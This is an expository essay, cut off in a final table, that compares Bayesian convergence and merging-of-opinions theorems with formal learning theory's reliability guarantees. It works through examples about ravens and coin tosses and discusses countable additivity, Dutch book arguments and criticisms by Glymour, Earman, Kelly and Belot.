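# Bayesian Convergence and Merging of Opinions Compared with the Reliability Guarantees of Formal Learning Theory

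## What do Bayesians and learning theorists each promise an inquirer?

Bayesian epistemology and formal learning theory are two accounts of how an inquirer should learn from evidence. A Bayesian holds degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability and revises them by one fixed rule as observations come in. A formal learning theorist asks of any procedure for turning observations into opinions whether it is bound to reach the truth if the observations keep coming. Both schools have proved that an inquirer who proceeds properly gets the right answer in the long run. Bayesians prove that this happens with probability one, while learning theorists require it on every sequence of observations compatible with the inquirer's assumptions.

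The Bayesian theorems go back to Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which showed that a person who starts with some belief in each of several hypotheses can expect repeated observation to make her nearly certain of the true one. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two people whose initial probabilities are suitably related come to agree as they share more evidence. Learning theory began with Hilary Putnam's 1963 criticism that the rules of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic were worse at detecting general patterns than other rules would be. Mark Gold independently arrived at the same idea of success in 1967 while working on how a child acquires a language (Schulte, *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference*, 2005). Kevin Kelly's *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996) developed this idea into a full philosophical programme. The book's description on PhilArchive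 describes the aim as a method whose logical structure guarantees eventual arrival at the truth, given the scientist's background assumptions.

Despite its name, formal learning theory is not about the psychology of learning, and it is older than the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning that computer scientists often mean by the phrase.

### An endless series of ravens

An ornithologist might examine ravens one after another, for ever, to find out whether all of them are black. If she wrote 1 for each black raven and 0 for any other, her complete record would be an infinite sequence of 1s and 0s, which learning theorists call a data stream. At any given time she has seen only a finite beginning of it.

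The hypothesis "all ravens are black" is true on exactly one data stream, the one consisting entirely of 1s. Schulte and Juhl (1996), in *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology*, identify a hypothesis with the set of data streams on which it is true. A minor drawback is that "all ravens are black" counts as true even if a white raven exists but is never observed.

The ornithologist may also have background knowledge, which Schulte represents as the set of data streams that might occur for all she knows. These are the admissible streams. If she knew that any nonblack raven would turn up among the first hundred, a hundred observations would answer her question. In what follows she has no such knowledge, so every sequence of 1s and 0s is admissible.

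A method is any rule that takes a finite run of observations and returns a verdict, a degree of belief, or no verdict yet. The rule covers every finite run that could occur, so it determines what the ornithologist would conclude even from records she will never see. One can therefore ask how the method would perform on each possible stream of observations.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002, revised June 2026) compares two methods for investigating whether all ravens are black. If the first raven observed is black, the bold method outputs "all ravens are black" and keeps that answer unless a nonblack raven appears. The sceptical method outputs only what the observations logically entail, so it gives no answer until a nonblack raven appears, and then outputs "not all ravens are black."

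If every raven is black, the bold method returns the right verdict from the first bird onwards, while the sceptical method never returns a verdict. If some raven is not black, both methods return the right verdict when the first non-black raven appears, and both keep it. The bold method therefore settles on the truth on every admissible stream, which is what learning theorists mean by calling a method reliable. The sceptical method fails only on the all-black stream.

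This is an unusual criticism of a sceptic, because the sceptical method never returns a false verdict, while the bold method may return one for a very long time. Learning theorists also grant the sceptic's main point, that no number of black ravens rules out a white one next. Their objection is that if all ravens are black, a person who wants an answer will never get one by the sceptical method. The bold method never makes an inquirer certain that its verdict is final, either. Learning theorists like to quote William James's phrase that "no bell tolls" when inquiry has found the truth.

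A method can also succeed in the long run and still give foolish answers in the short run. The philosopher Wesley Salmon raised this objection to justifying methods by their long-run success. Schulte illustrates it with a rule that estimates a coin's chance of heads as 1 for the first thousand tosses, whatever the results, and then uses the observed frequency of heads. In the long run, this rule reaches the same estimate as a sensible one. Learning theorists respond by requiring more than eventual truth, for instance that a method change its verdict as few times as possible. The bold method changes its verdict at most once. A contrary method that starts with "some raven is not black" must eventually switch to "all ravens are black" if every raven it sees is black, or it would fail when all ravens are black. A white raven arriving after the switch then forces a second change. So as long as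 only black ravens have appeared, a reliable method that minimizes changes can only return "all ravens are black" or give no verdict. These requirements don't settle how long it may go without a verdict.

### What a method can be sure of achieving

Some questions are harder than the one about ravens. In *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, Kelly and Schulte (1995) grade hypotheses by the best performance any method can achieve on them. Four of their grades matter for the comparison with Bayesians.

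| The hypothesis is | if some method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| verifiable (with certainty) | withholds judgement at first and then returns "true" at some stage, on exactly the streams where the hypothesis is true | "Some raven is not black": the first nonblack raven proves it. |
| refutable (with certainty) | withholds judgement at first and then returns "false" at some stage, on exactly the streams where the hypothesis is false | "All ravens are black": the first nonblack raven disproves it. |
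| decidable in the limit | settles on the right verdict, true or false, on every admissible stream | "Exactly one raven is not black": return "false" until one appears, "true" until a second appears, then "false" for good. |
| verifiable in the limit | settles on "true" on exactly the streams where the hypothesis is true, and may waver for ever on the rest | "Only finitely many ravens are not black": return "true" whenever the latest raven is black, and "false" otherwise. |

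The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a hypothesis verifiable if, whenever it is true, the observations eventually entail it, and refutable if, whenever it is false, they eventually contradict it. These definitions of the two certain grades don't mention methods, but they are equivalent to the ones that do. Every verifiable or refutable hypothesis is also decidable in the limit, since a method can return a default verdict until a proof or counterexample arrives.

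No method can decide the hypothesis in the last row of the table. Schulte and Juhl prove this for a similar question, whether there are only finitely many kinds of elementary particle, and the argument carries over to ravens. A demon chooses which ravens the method sees. He shows nonblack ravens until the method returns "infinitely many are not black", then black ones until it returns "only finitely many", then nonblack ones again, and so on. If the method keeps switching, it never settles on an answer. If it settles on "only finitely many", the demon goes on showing nonblack ravens, so the answer is false. If it settles on "infinitely many", he goes on showing black ones, and the answer is also false. The demon responds only to the method's answers, not to how it reaches them, so the argument applies to every method.

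An inquirer's assumptions can make such a question answerable. In the encyclopedia's example, the inquirer assumes that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. No finite record contradicts either hypothesis, so the bold strategy of keeping a conjecture until something refutes it can keep a false one for ever, with each contrary swan counted as another exception. A method that works starts with either conjecture and switches when more than 70 per cent of the swans seen so far have the other colour. The exceptions eventually run out, so the proportion of the true colour approaches 100 per cent and the method settles on the true hypothesis. The method is reliable because the assumption prevents the demon from presenting any stream in which both colours keep appearing.

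Schulte and Juhl take from Kelly a general test, on which a hypothesis is decidable in the limit if and only if both it and its negation are countable disjunctions of refutable hypotheses. "Only finitely many ravens are not black" is such a disjunction, since it amounts to "none, or at most one, or at most two, and so on", and observing one non-black raven too many would refute any of these. Its negation is not such a disjunction, so the hypothesis is not decidable in the limit.

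### A Bayesian among the ravens

A Bayesian approaches the same question with degrees of belief. *Essays on Learning and Induction* describes Bayesian agents as beginning inquiry with subjective probabilities that represent their confidence in the events that interest them. An agent's probability for a hypothesis H before she sees the evidence is its prior probability. When she learns evidence E, she replaces the prior with her old probability of H given E, which is P(H and E) divided by P(E). This rule is called conditionalization, and the new value is the posterior probability.

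Suppose the ornithologist gives "all ravens are black" a prior of 1/10. She spreads the other 9/10 over the possible places of the first nonblack raven, with half of it on the first bird, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third and so on. If the hypothesis is false, the probability that the first n ravens are all black is then 1/2ⁿ, and conditionalization gives the hypothesis a posterior of

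0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/2ⁿ)

after n black ravens. That is about 0.18 after one raven, 0.78 after five and 0.99 after ten. It approaches 1 without reaching it. A single nonblack raven sends it to 0, where it stays.

Conditionalization from a given prior is therefore a method in the learning theorists' sense, though it returns a probability rather than a verdict, as the bold method does. Schulte explicitly allows for degrees of belief in the framework. One can require that the posterior of a true generalisation eventually stay above 1/2, the standard Putnam used against Carnap, or that it come arbitrarily close to 1. This ornithologist meets both requirements on every admissible stream. In the short run, however, her prior can make her change her verdict more often than the bold method, which needs at most one change. If she reports whichever answer she thinks more likely, she begins with "not all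 black", switches to "all black" at the fourth raven, and switches back if a white one turns up later.

### Probability one and every stream

With a different prior, she could regard the colour of each raven as an independent toss of a fair coin. The first n ravens are then all black with probability 1/2ⁿ. The all-black stream is one of many streams that begin with n black ravens, so its probability is at most 1/2ⁿ for every n, and must therefore be zero.

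Like the all-black stream, every particular infinite sequence of heads and tails has probability zero, by the same reasoning. Yet if someone tossed a fair coin forever, some sequence would come up, so an event of probability zero is not necessarily impossible. A set of probability zero can also be very large. The streams on which every even-numbered raven is black form such a set under the coin prior, since the first n even-numbered ravens are all black with probability 1/2ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. But the odd-numbered ravens can be any colour, so this set has as many members as the set of all streams, which is uncountable.

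The ornithologist with the coin prior gives "all ravens are black" probability zero. Conditionalization never raises it, because even after a thousand black ravens she gives the next one only a one-half probability of being black. Her posterior of zero is correct on every stream that contains a nonblack raven and wrong only on the stream in which every raven is black. Because she gives that stream probability zero, she assigns probability one to being right about the hypothesis, even though she will be wrong if it is true.

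Both promises concern the set of data streams on which a method reaches the truth about a hypothesis. A Bayesian convergence theorem guarantees that this set has probability one under some stated probability measure, usually the inquirer's own prior. Learning theorists require the set to contain every admissible stream, which is a stricter condition. A method that meets it also succeeds with probability one under any measure that gives the admissible streams probability one, but the coin prior shows that the converse fails.

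The Bayesian promise is weaker, but it covers some questions on which learning theorists cannot promise success without further assumptions. For example, no method decides on every stream whether only finitely many ravens are nonblack. A Bayesian with an ordinary prior can still be certain of reaching the truth about it, because the streams on which she fails have total probability zero. A learning theorist states in advance which streams she is setting aside, whereas the Bayesian's exceptions follow from her prior, and the theorem gives their total probability without listing them.

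Bayesians respond to the case of the coin prior by advising against giving a serious hypothesis probability zero. The first ornithologist followed that advice, and it is enough for "all ravens are black", but not in general. Juhl and Kelly's *Realism, Convergence, and Additivity* (1994) describes a coherent agent who gives a simple universal hypothesis positive probability until the evidence refutes it, yet fails to find the truth about it on uncountably many streams. A trivial method that checks only whether the evidence has logically refuted the hypothesis finds the truth on every stream. The agent's failures must occur on streams where the hypothesis is true, since on the others a refutation arrives and the posterior drops to zero. The hypothesis must therefore be true on many streams, as "every even-numbered raven is black" is, so that the colors of the other ravens can mislead the agent.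 The agent still "almost surely" succeeds in the usual Bayesian sense, because its own prior gives the whole set of failures probability zero. Juhl and Kelly add that this guarantee depends on countable additivity, the axiom that the probability of a countable union of disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities.

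## Why is a Bayesian certain of reaching the truth, and what is that certainty worth?

A Bayesian's certainty of reaching the truth comes from a theorem that covers practically any hypothesis about a data stream. An inquirer starts with a countably additive prior over the streams and conditionalizes on each observation as it arrives. With probability one by her own prior, her posterior for the hypothesis then approaches 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Her prior gives probability zero to the set of streams on which this does not happen, which is called the failure set of her prior for that hypothesis.

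Suppose the ornithologist who gave "all ravens are black" a prior of 1/10 raises it to 1/2. She spreads the other half over the places of the first nonblack raven in the same pattern as before, so that number n gets 1/2 × 2⁻ⁿ. Call this the halving prior. Ten black ravens rule out the first ten places. The remaining places had a total prior of 1/2 × 1/1024, or 1/2048, so her posterior for "all ravens are black" is

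(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2048) = 1024/1025,

or about 0.999. As with her earlier prior, she reaches the truth on every stream, so her failure set for this hypothesis is empty. For "only finitely many ravens are not black", which no method decides on every stream, every inquirer has a failure set with something in it.

The theorem applies to each hypothesis separately. An ornithologist with the coin prior, who treats each raven's colour as the toss of a fair coin, gives probability zero to every hypothesis of the form "the complete record will be exactly this stream", and no evidence changes that. Whatever stream occurs, one of these hypotheses is true. This is consistent with the theorem because each hypothesis has a failure set containing a single stream, which has probability zero. There are uncountably many such sets, so countable additivity puts no limit on the probability of their union.

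### How the proof works

The usual proof treats the posterior as a price. If a ticket pays one dollar when the hypothesis is true, an inquirer who gives the hypothesis probability 0.4 regards 40 cents as a fair price for the ticket. Under conditionalization, her present probability equals the average of the posteriors she might have after the next observation, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. With the halving prior, for example, her probability for "all ravens are black" starts at 1/2. The first raven is black with probability 3/4, which would raise her probability to 2/3, and nonblack with probability 1/4, which would lower it to 0. The weighted average is 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/2. Mathematicians call a sequence of values with this property a martingale.

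So, by her own probabilities, nobody can expect to make money by trading tickets at her prices. Suppose a trader buys a ticket whenever the price falls to 40 cents or less and sells it when the price reaches 60 cents or more. Each round trip earns him at least 20 cents, and he can lose at most 40 cents, on a last ticket whose price never recovers. Since his expected gain is zero, the expected number of round trips is at most 40/20, or two, however long he trades. The probability of k or more round trips is therefore at most 2/k, and the probability that they never stop is zero. The same reasoning works for any other pair of prices, so with probability one the posterior approaches some limit instead of swinging back and forth forever.

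That limit might in principle be 0.7. To show that it is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false, the proof replaces the hypothesis with a claim that finitely many observations settle. For example, "the first ten ravens are black" disagrees with "all ravens are black" only if the first nonblack raven comes after the tenth, which has probability 1/2048 under the halving prior. Under a countably additive prior, every hypothesis has substitutes of this kind that match it as closely as one likes, which *Essays on Learning and Induction* calls the approximation property. Once the inquirer has made the observations that settle the substitute, her posterior for the hypothesis differs from the substitute's truth value (1 or 0) by at most her posterior for a mismatch between the two. The mismatch had a tiny prior probability, and since her posteriors average out to her prior, she is unlikely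 to give it a large one later. Her posterior for the hypothesis is therefore very probably close to the hypothesis's truth value, so the limit must equal that value with probability one.

The argument uses countable additivity twice. The bound of 2/k holds for trading up to any finite date, but extending it to trading without end requires the axiom. The axiom also guarantees that the close substitutes exist.

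### From Savage to the general theorem

Savage's own result was narrower. His inquirer considers several hypotheses about a repeatable experiment, each assigning different chances to the possible outcomes. Suppose she wonders whether a coin is biased two-thirds towards heads or two-thirds towards tails, and begins with even odds. Each head doubles the odds on the first bias and each tail halves them. If the coin favours heads, sixty tosses will show about twenty more heads than tails, and the odds will be about a million to one. Savage proved that as the number of observations grows, the probability she assigns to ending up more than 99% confident in the true hypothesis approaches 1, and that the same holds for any other level of confidence below 100%.

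Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, endorsed Mary Hesse's complaint that the theorem's assumptions do not hold even approximately in actual scientific work. Later theorems answer much of this complaint. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved in 1982 that convergence does not require repeated or independent trials. For hypotheses stated in a formal language rich enough for arithmetic, they require only that the possible evidence distinguish any two ways the world might be. In a 1990 paper that reappears as Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012), *An Approach to Consensus and Certainty with Increasing Evidence*, Schervish and Seidenfeld set out to strengthen Savage's results on both certainty and agreement. They were defending "personalism", the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, applies one of their theorems to an inquirer who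 sees a binary sequence one digit at a time and wants to know whether it is the expansion of a rational number. No finite run of digits settles this, yet any inquirer with a countably additive prior is certain of converging to the right answer.

### Who says the failures are negligible?

Savage concluded that, given abundant data, "the person is almost certain to become highly convinced of the truth." Glymour finds this misleading, because for someone who holds that probabilities are degrees of belief, "almost certain" describes a degree of belief. The theorem therefore shows that an ideally rational Bayesian is certain she will come to believe the truth, but it does not show that she will. Glymour allows that this may reassure people who are already Bayesians, but thinks it gives others no reason to become Bayesians.

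John Earman, in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), called the theorems "narcissistic" for the same reason. Kelly made a similar criticism in *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*. His standard allows an inquirer to disregard a data stream only if her background assumptions rule it out, and giving a stream probability zero does not rule it out.

This certainty can mean little, as the example of two ornithologists, Ada and Beth, shows. They want to know whether only finitely many ravens are nonblack. Ada has the coin prior. There are only countably many streams with finitely many nonblack ravens, and she gives each of them probability zero, so by countable additivity she gives the hypothesis probability zero. Beth lists those same streams and gives 9/10 to the first, 9/100 to the second, 9/1000 to the third and so on, a construction that Belot uses. These probabilities sum to one, so she gives the hypothesis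 probability one. Neither will ever change her mind, because every finite run of ravens has positive probability under both priors and no finite run bears on the question. On every stream, one of them is right forever and the other is wrong forever, yet each gives probability one to being right.

The usual Bayesian advice, never to give a serious hypothesis probability zero, excludes both Ada's prior and Beth's. But the theorem doesn't require this, and both priors meet all the theorem's conditions. Following the advice doesn't eliminate the failures either. A mixture of the two priors gives the hypothesis a probability between 0 and 1, but it has its own failure set, to which it gives probability zero. Belot concludes that Bayesianism requires a kind of arrogance. Adam Elga replies that it does so only for countably additive priors.

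A Bayesian can fairly say that the theorem has some content. If the ornithologist with the halving prior ignored the ravens and stayed at 1/2, she would be certain, by that same prior, never to get near the truth. Someone who expects her own method to fail has a reason to change it before she begins, but she never has that reason if she conditionalizes. It is sensible to require this of a method, but the requirement does not help anyone choose a prior, because every countably additive prior meets it, including Ada's and Beth's.

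### How long the long run is

Earman also emphasised that the theorem sets no limit on how long convergence may take. An ornithologist could give "all ravens are black" a prior of 1/2, as before, but assign probability 1/2 × 1/(n(n+1)) to the first nonblack raven being number n, which shrinks more slowly than in the halving prior. Her posterior after n black ravens is then (n+1)/(n+2), which is 11/12 after ten birds. She needs 998 birds to reach 0.999, compared with ten under the halving prior. Another ornithologist might put the other 1/2 entirely on the first nonblack raven coming after the millionth bird. The theorem would apply to her too, but she would still be at 1/2 after a million black ravens.

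Each of these priors does determine how soon the inquirer can be confident of being near the truth. *Essays on Learning and Induction* explains that, for countably additive priors, convergence with probability one is equivalent to a stronger property called almost uniform convergence. This means that for any margin of error and any level of confidence short of certainty, there is a number of observations after which she is that confident of staying within the margin for good. With the halving prior, she is 2047/2048 sure that, from the tenth raven on, she will always be within 1/1025 of the truth. She will not be if the first nonblack raven arrives after the tenth.

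The timetable is only as reliable as the prior that produced it. If the first nonblack raven is number 5,000, this ornithologist will be nearly certain of a falsehood for almost 5,000 observations, and she cannot detect the error from her calculations. The learning theorists' bold method, which outputs "all ravens are black" until a counterexample appears, is wrong for exactly as long. Slow convergence is therefore a reason to distrust all long-run guarantees, and Bayesian ones are no more vulnerable to it than others. But Bayesian results are easier to misread, because a posterior of 0.999 seems to show that convergence is nearly complete.

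### Theories that agree on every observation

No amount of evidence will change a Bayesian's odds between two theories that assign the same probability to every possible run of observations. Conditionalization multiplies those odds by the ratio of the probabilities the theories assign to the evidence, and that ratio is always 1.

Earman pressed this point against the hope that Bayesian convergence could settle disputes over scientific theories about unobservable things. In an example from Belot, someone who hears only the results of a coin's tosses must work out both its bias and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. If she starts with probability 1/2 for nickel and 1/4 each for dime and quarter, and thinks denomination has nothing to do with bias, she will become nearly certain of the bias, but her probabilities for the denomination will never change. In the cases that worried Earman,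 two theories might posit different unobservable entities but predict the same measurements, so a Bayesian can end up preferring one only if she preferred it at the start.

The convergence theorem does not apply here, since "the coin is a nickel" is not a hypothesis about the data stream. Gaifman and Snir exclude such cases by requiring evidence that distinguishes any two possibilities. Geoffrey Hellman, who defends Bayesian methods in *Bayes and Beyond* (1997), concedes that the related theorems about agreement between Bayesians are of limited use where evidence leaves the choice of theory open. An inquirer facing Belot's coin has no false confidence about its denomination, because she expects never to learn it. Learning theory does no better, because any method that sees only the tosses must give the same answer for a nickel and a dime with the same record.

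### What countable additivity rules out

Kelly's other criticism concerns countable additivity, an axiom that most textbooks treat as a technicality. Suppose an ornithologist gives probability 1/2 to "all ravens are black" and 1/2 to "some raven is not black", and thinks the first nonblack raven is equally likely to appear at any position in an infinite sequence of observations. She must give each position probability zero, because any positive probability, however small, would add up to more than 1/2 over enough positions. Countable additivity forbids this, because it requires the probabilities of all the positions to add up to 1/2, and infinitely many zeros add up to zero. Finite additivity, a weaker axiom that covers only sums of finitely many probabilities, allows it.

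With this stubborn prior, the probability that the first ten ravens are all black is 1, since the first non-black raven had probability zero of appearing at each of those ten places. Conditioning on something that already had probability 1 changes nothing, so after ten black ravens her probability that all ravens are black is still 1/2. The same is true after any number of black ravens, so if all ravens are black, she will never learn it.

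The trouble remains even if she gives positive probability to everything she could actually see. Suppose she puts 1/4 on the places in the halving pattern and leaves the remaining 1/4 evenly spread, so that every place has some positive probability. After n black ravens, her posterior for "all ravens are black" is (1/2) / (3/4 + 1/4 × 2⁻ⁿ), which rises from 1/2 towards 2/3 and never passes it.

Kelly argues from cases like these that countable additivity builds in an inductive assumption. Anyone who accepts the axiom and gives probability 1/2 to "some raven is not black" must also accept that, for some number n, the first nonblack raven will very probably be among the first n observed, if one ever appears. For the halving prior, n is about ten. A sceptic about induction would deny being entitled to any such number, so the axiom assumes what she doubts. Juhl and Kelly present this point on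 the sceptic's behalf, in a debate over whether science can be trusted to find the truth.

Without the axiom, even a guarantee that holds "with probability one" loses much of its value. *Essays on Learning and Induction* illustrates this with an infinite lottery of the kind the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti discussed, in which each ticket has probability zero of winning. In the raven version, someone is certain that a nonblack raven will turn up, but gives probability zero to each place where it could appear. If she uses the bold method, she is certain that it will eventually give the right answer, but for any given date she is also certain that it will still be giving the wrong one.

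The same work identifies more exactly which assumption is responsible. A prior converges to the truth in probability for every hypothesis if and only if it has the approximation property used in the proof above. Convergence in probability means that the probability of being off by more than any given margin shrinks to zero. The stubborn prior lacks the approximation property. Under it, any claim that finitely many observations settle disagrees with "all ravens are black" with probability at least 1/2, because the claim either fails on the all-black stream or holds on every stream that starts with enough black ravens. Some merely finitely additive priors do have the property, so dropping countable additivity does not by itself produce a sceptic. Kelly's complaint applies more precisely to the assumption that finite observation can come close to settling everything.

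His complaint also doesn't apply to Savage's original theorem, at least when the inquirer considers finitely many chance hypotheses. That theorem deals with finitely many possible results for each number of tosses, so it needs only finite additivity. Countable additivity matters a great deal in the limit, but it guarantees nothing by any particular time. The ornithologist who expects no nonblack raven among the first million birds obeys the axiom, yet for a million birds her opinion of "all ravens are black" is the same as the stubborn ornithologist's. How fast anyone learns in practice depends on the shape of the prior, which the axiom barely restricts.

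### Arguments for the axiom

Bayesians need a reason for countable additivity other than that it delivers convergence. One candidate is a Dutch book argument, which shows that a person with particular probabilities would accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The stubborn ornithologist thinks zero is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the first nonblack raven is number 1, and the same for number 2, number 3 and every other number. She also thinks 50 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if all ravens are black. If she sells all these tickets, she receives 50 cents and must pay out exactly one dollar on every possible stream.

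This requires infinitely many bets. The standard objection, which goes back to de Finetti, is that one must assume infinitely many fair bets are fair when taken together, which is very nearly the axiom itself. Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, replies that a standard argument against any valid Dutch book of this kind is too hasty because it conflates different senses in which an infinite series of payoffs can converge. In the ornithologist's case, at least, the total payoff is clear because exactly one ticket pays on each stream. She could still consistently reject the package by refusing to judge infinite collections of bets one bet at a time.

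Lester Dubins found a paradox that needs only two transactions. The ornithologist with the mixed prior, whose posterior stalls at 2/3, can illustrate it. Suppose the two parts of her prior for a nonblack raven correspond to two causes, albinism and paint. Under albinism, the position of the first such bird follows the halving pattern, while under paint every position is equally likely. Before looking, she thinks that if a nonblack raven turns up, the two causes are equally likely. Suppose she can observe the bird's colour but not its cause. Whatever the bird's number, that number has probability zero under paint and positive probability under albinism, so she becomes certain of albinism. She knows in advance that any nonblack raven will make her certain of albinism, yet she starts at even odds.

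A bookmaker can exploit this. He gives her 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the first nonblack raven is an albino and refunds his money if all ravens are black. When the first nonblack raven appears, she is certain that the ticket will pay, so she will give him a dollar to buy it back. She loses 50 cents if a nonblack raven ever appears and breaks even otherwise. This works only against someone who takes the albino pattern seriously alongside the even spread, but it would be strange to defend the even spread as open-mindedness and then refuse to consider any other pattern.

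Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, treats Dubins's paradox as a serious drawback of rejecting countable additivity, but points out that a much weaker rule would block it. De Finetti accepted the drawback because he thought a fair lottery over all the whole numbers should be permissible. Savage did not require countable additivity either, and Liu (2020), in *Countable Additivity, Idealisation, and Conceptual Realism*, finds his reason inconclusive. None of these arguments quite answers Kelly. A sceptic who spreads her probability evenly over the possible positions of the first nonblack raven will object to any rule that forbids this, even one weaker than countable additivity. The Dubins case does show that her even spread commits her to some very odd betting behaviour, which is a better reply than mathematical convenience.

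### Probability as a logic

Another way to answer Glymour and Kelly is to give up the claim that Bayesian reasoning ensures success. Howson (1997), in *A Logic of Induction*, takes from Frank Ramsey and de Finetti the idea that the laws of probability are conditions of consistency on a person's judgements of uncertainty. He defines a degree of belief as the betting rate that the person thinks favours neither side. Someone whose rates break the laws of probability can be made to lose whatever happens. On this view a prior is like a premise, and a valid argument from a false premise can have a false conclusion without any fault in the logic.

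Howson also explains why it is hard to replace the premise with a neutral one. Suppose someone knows only that a mixture contains between one-third and three times as much wine as water. Spreading probability evenly over the ratio of wine to water gives a probability of 3/8 that there is more than twice as much wine as water. Spreading it evenly over the ratio of water to wine gives 1/16. Some rules for choosing a prior, such as the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys's, avoid such conflicts. But Howson finds the choice among them rather arbitrary, and Jeffreys's rule can give strange results.

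The reply is fair, and it accounts well for Ada and Beth, who reason flawlessly from opposite premises. But it undermines the use Bayesians had made of Savage's theorem. Glymour brought the theorem up because Bayesians had offered it in answer to the complaint that nothing in their theory connects what a person infers with what is true. If the prior is a premise, the theorem shows only that an inquirer's confidence in her own success follows from what she already assumed.

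The status of countable additivity also matters more on the logical view. If consistency requires the axiom, then every consistent inquirer is certain of reaching the truth about any given hypothesis, and she must reject the sceptic's prior on logical grounds alone. If consistency requires only finite additivity, she may hold that prior, observe nothing but black ravens forever and keep her probability at 1/2 without breaking any rule.

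## When do Bayesians who start out disagreeing come to agree?

If a prior is like a premise, two people with different priors can reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree. Bayesians usually answer that the disagreement shrinks as shared evidence accumulates. Edwards, Lindman and Savage wrote in 1963 that this merging of opinions is "one reason why empirical research is called 'objective'". Nielsen and Stewart quote this remark in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* in order to dispute it. The main theorem behind such remarks is Blackwell and Dubins's from 1962.

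### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Paula and Quentin watch the same data stream and conditionalize on everything they see. Her prior P and his prior Q are both countably additive. The distance between them at any time is the largest gap between their probabilities for any one event. It is 0 if they agree about everything and 1 if one of them gives probability 1 to an event that the other gives probability 0. The events include claims about the next observation and about the infinite future, such as "the frequency of heads will approach exactly 1/2".

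Blackwell and Dubins proved that if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that Q gives probability zero to every event to which P does, then with Q-probability one the distance between the two posteriors approaches zero. Quentin is therefore certain that he and Paula will come to agree. Paula is also certain of this if P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q.

Suppose Quentin is sure that a coin is fair. Paula gives half her credence to its being fair and half to its landing heads nine times in ten. Any event she gives probability zero also has probability zero for a fair coin, so the condition holds. Each head multiplies her odds on the bias by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each tail by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, so one head and one tail multiply them by 0.36. After ten heads in twenty tosses, her odds on the bias are 0.36¹⁰, about 0.00004. The distance between her and Quentin equals the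 credence she still gives to the bias, so it has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.00004.

If eighteen of the twenty tosses had landed heads, Paula's odds would be about 1,574 to 1 in favour of the bias, and the distance would be above 0.999. Quentin would still be sure the coin was fair. This does not contradict the theorem, because he gives probability zero to the streams on which heads keep coming up at that rate. Paula gave those streams probability 1/2 at the start, so she was never certain that they would come to agree.

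Part of the theorem follows from the convergence theorem, by which Paula gives probability one to reaching the truth about any given hypothesis. By absolute continuity, Quentin is also sure that she will reach it. He is sure that he will reach it too, so he is sure that they will come to agree. But this argument takes hypotheses one at a time, and agreement could come later for some than for others. Blackwell and Dubins's result is stronger, because it makes Quentin sure that there is a time after which his probabilities and Paula's are close for all events at once.

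### Why the theorem holds

The proof uses the ratio Zₙ of Q's probability for the first n observations to P's. In the coin example, Zₙ starts at 1. It approaches 2 if the frequency of heads approaches 1/2, because Paula's initial credence that the coin was fair was only 1/2, and it approaches 0 if the frequency approaches 0.9. The limit, Z, is called the density of Q with respect to P. It gives each data stream a weight that turns P's probabilities into Q's. The density exists only if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, because no weight can turn a probability of zero under P into a positive probability under Q.

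QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, derives an exact formula for the distance after n observations. The distance is the average gap between Z and Zₙ, calculated with Paula's current probabilities, divided by twice Zₙ. If her credence in the biased coin is c, then Zₙ is 2(1 − c), while Z will be 2 with probability 1 − c and 0 with probability c. The average gap is therefore 4c(1 − c). Dividing this by twice Zₙ, or 4(1 − c), gives a distance of c, as before.

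Under P, the sequence Zₙ is a martingale, like the ticket prices in the proof of the convergence theorem. It converges to Z with P-probability one, and a further argument shows that the average gap in the formula then shrinks to zero. Because Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, these results also hold with Q-probability one.

Dividing by Zₙ could still keep the distance from approaching zero if Zₙ approached zero too. This happens on the streams with 90 per cent heads, where the distance approaches 1. But the streams on which Q's density is zero together have probability zero under Q, so Quentin is certain of avoiding them.

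### Agreeing about the next toss

Ursula has never seen the coin and spreads her credence evenly over all possible biases. After k heads in n tosses, her probability that the next toss lands heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is 1/2 after ten heads in twenty tosses. If the coin is fair, her forecasts approach Quentin's with probability one.

Yet the distance between them is 1 before the first toss and stays 1 after every toss. Quentin gives probability 1 to the claim that the limiting frequency of heads is exactly 1/2. Ursula gives it probability 0, since 1/2 is a single point among all the biases she considers, and conditionalization never raises a probability of zero. The theorem does not apply because Q is not absolutely continuous with respect to her prior.

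Whether this matters depends on what the two Bayesians want their probabilities for. Kalai and Lehrer (1992), in *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions*, a working paper published in 1994, were interested in games that the same players repeat forever. Players who learn to predict one another's moves can settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Noguchi (2015), in *Merging with a set of probability measures*, explains that such players don't need full merging because they care less about later rounds than earlier ones, so opinions about the infinite future are of no use to them.

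Kalai and Lehrer's weaker requirement, weak merging, is that the two forecasts of any fixed number of coming observations become close. This happens whenever the forecasts of the next observation become close, because a forecast of the next ten tosses, for example, combines ten one-toss forecasts. In *Compatible Measures and Merging* (1996), Lehrer and Smorodinsky relaxed the requirement further to almost weak merging, which lets the forecasts keep differing at some times as long as the fraction of such times tends to zero. They show that almost weak merging holds in many cases without absolute continuity.

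Suppose Victor believes that the coin is fair on every toss except numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when its chance of heads is 0.9. He and Quentin will always differ by 0.4 on those tosses, but they will agree on all but ten of the first thousand.

| Quentin, who is sure the coin is fair, and | Merging | Weak merging | Almost weak merging |
|---|---|---|---|
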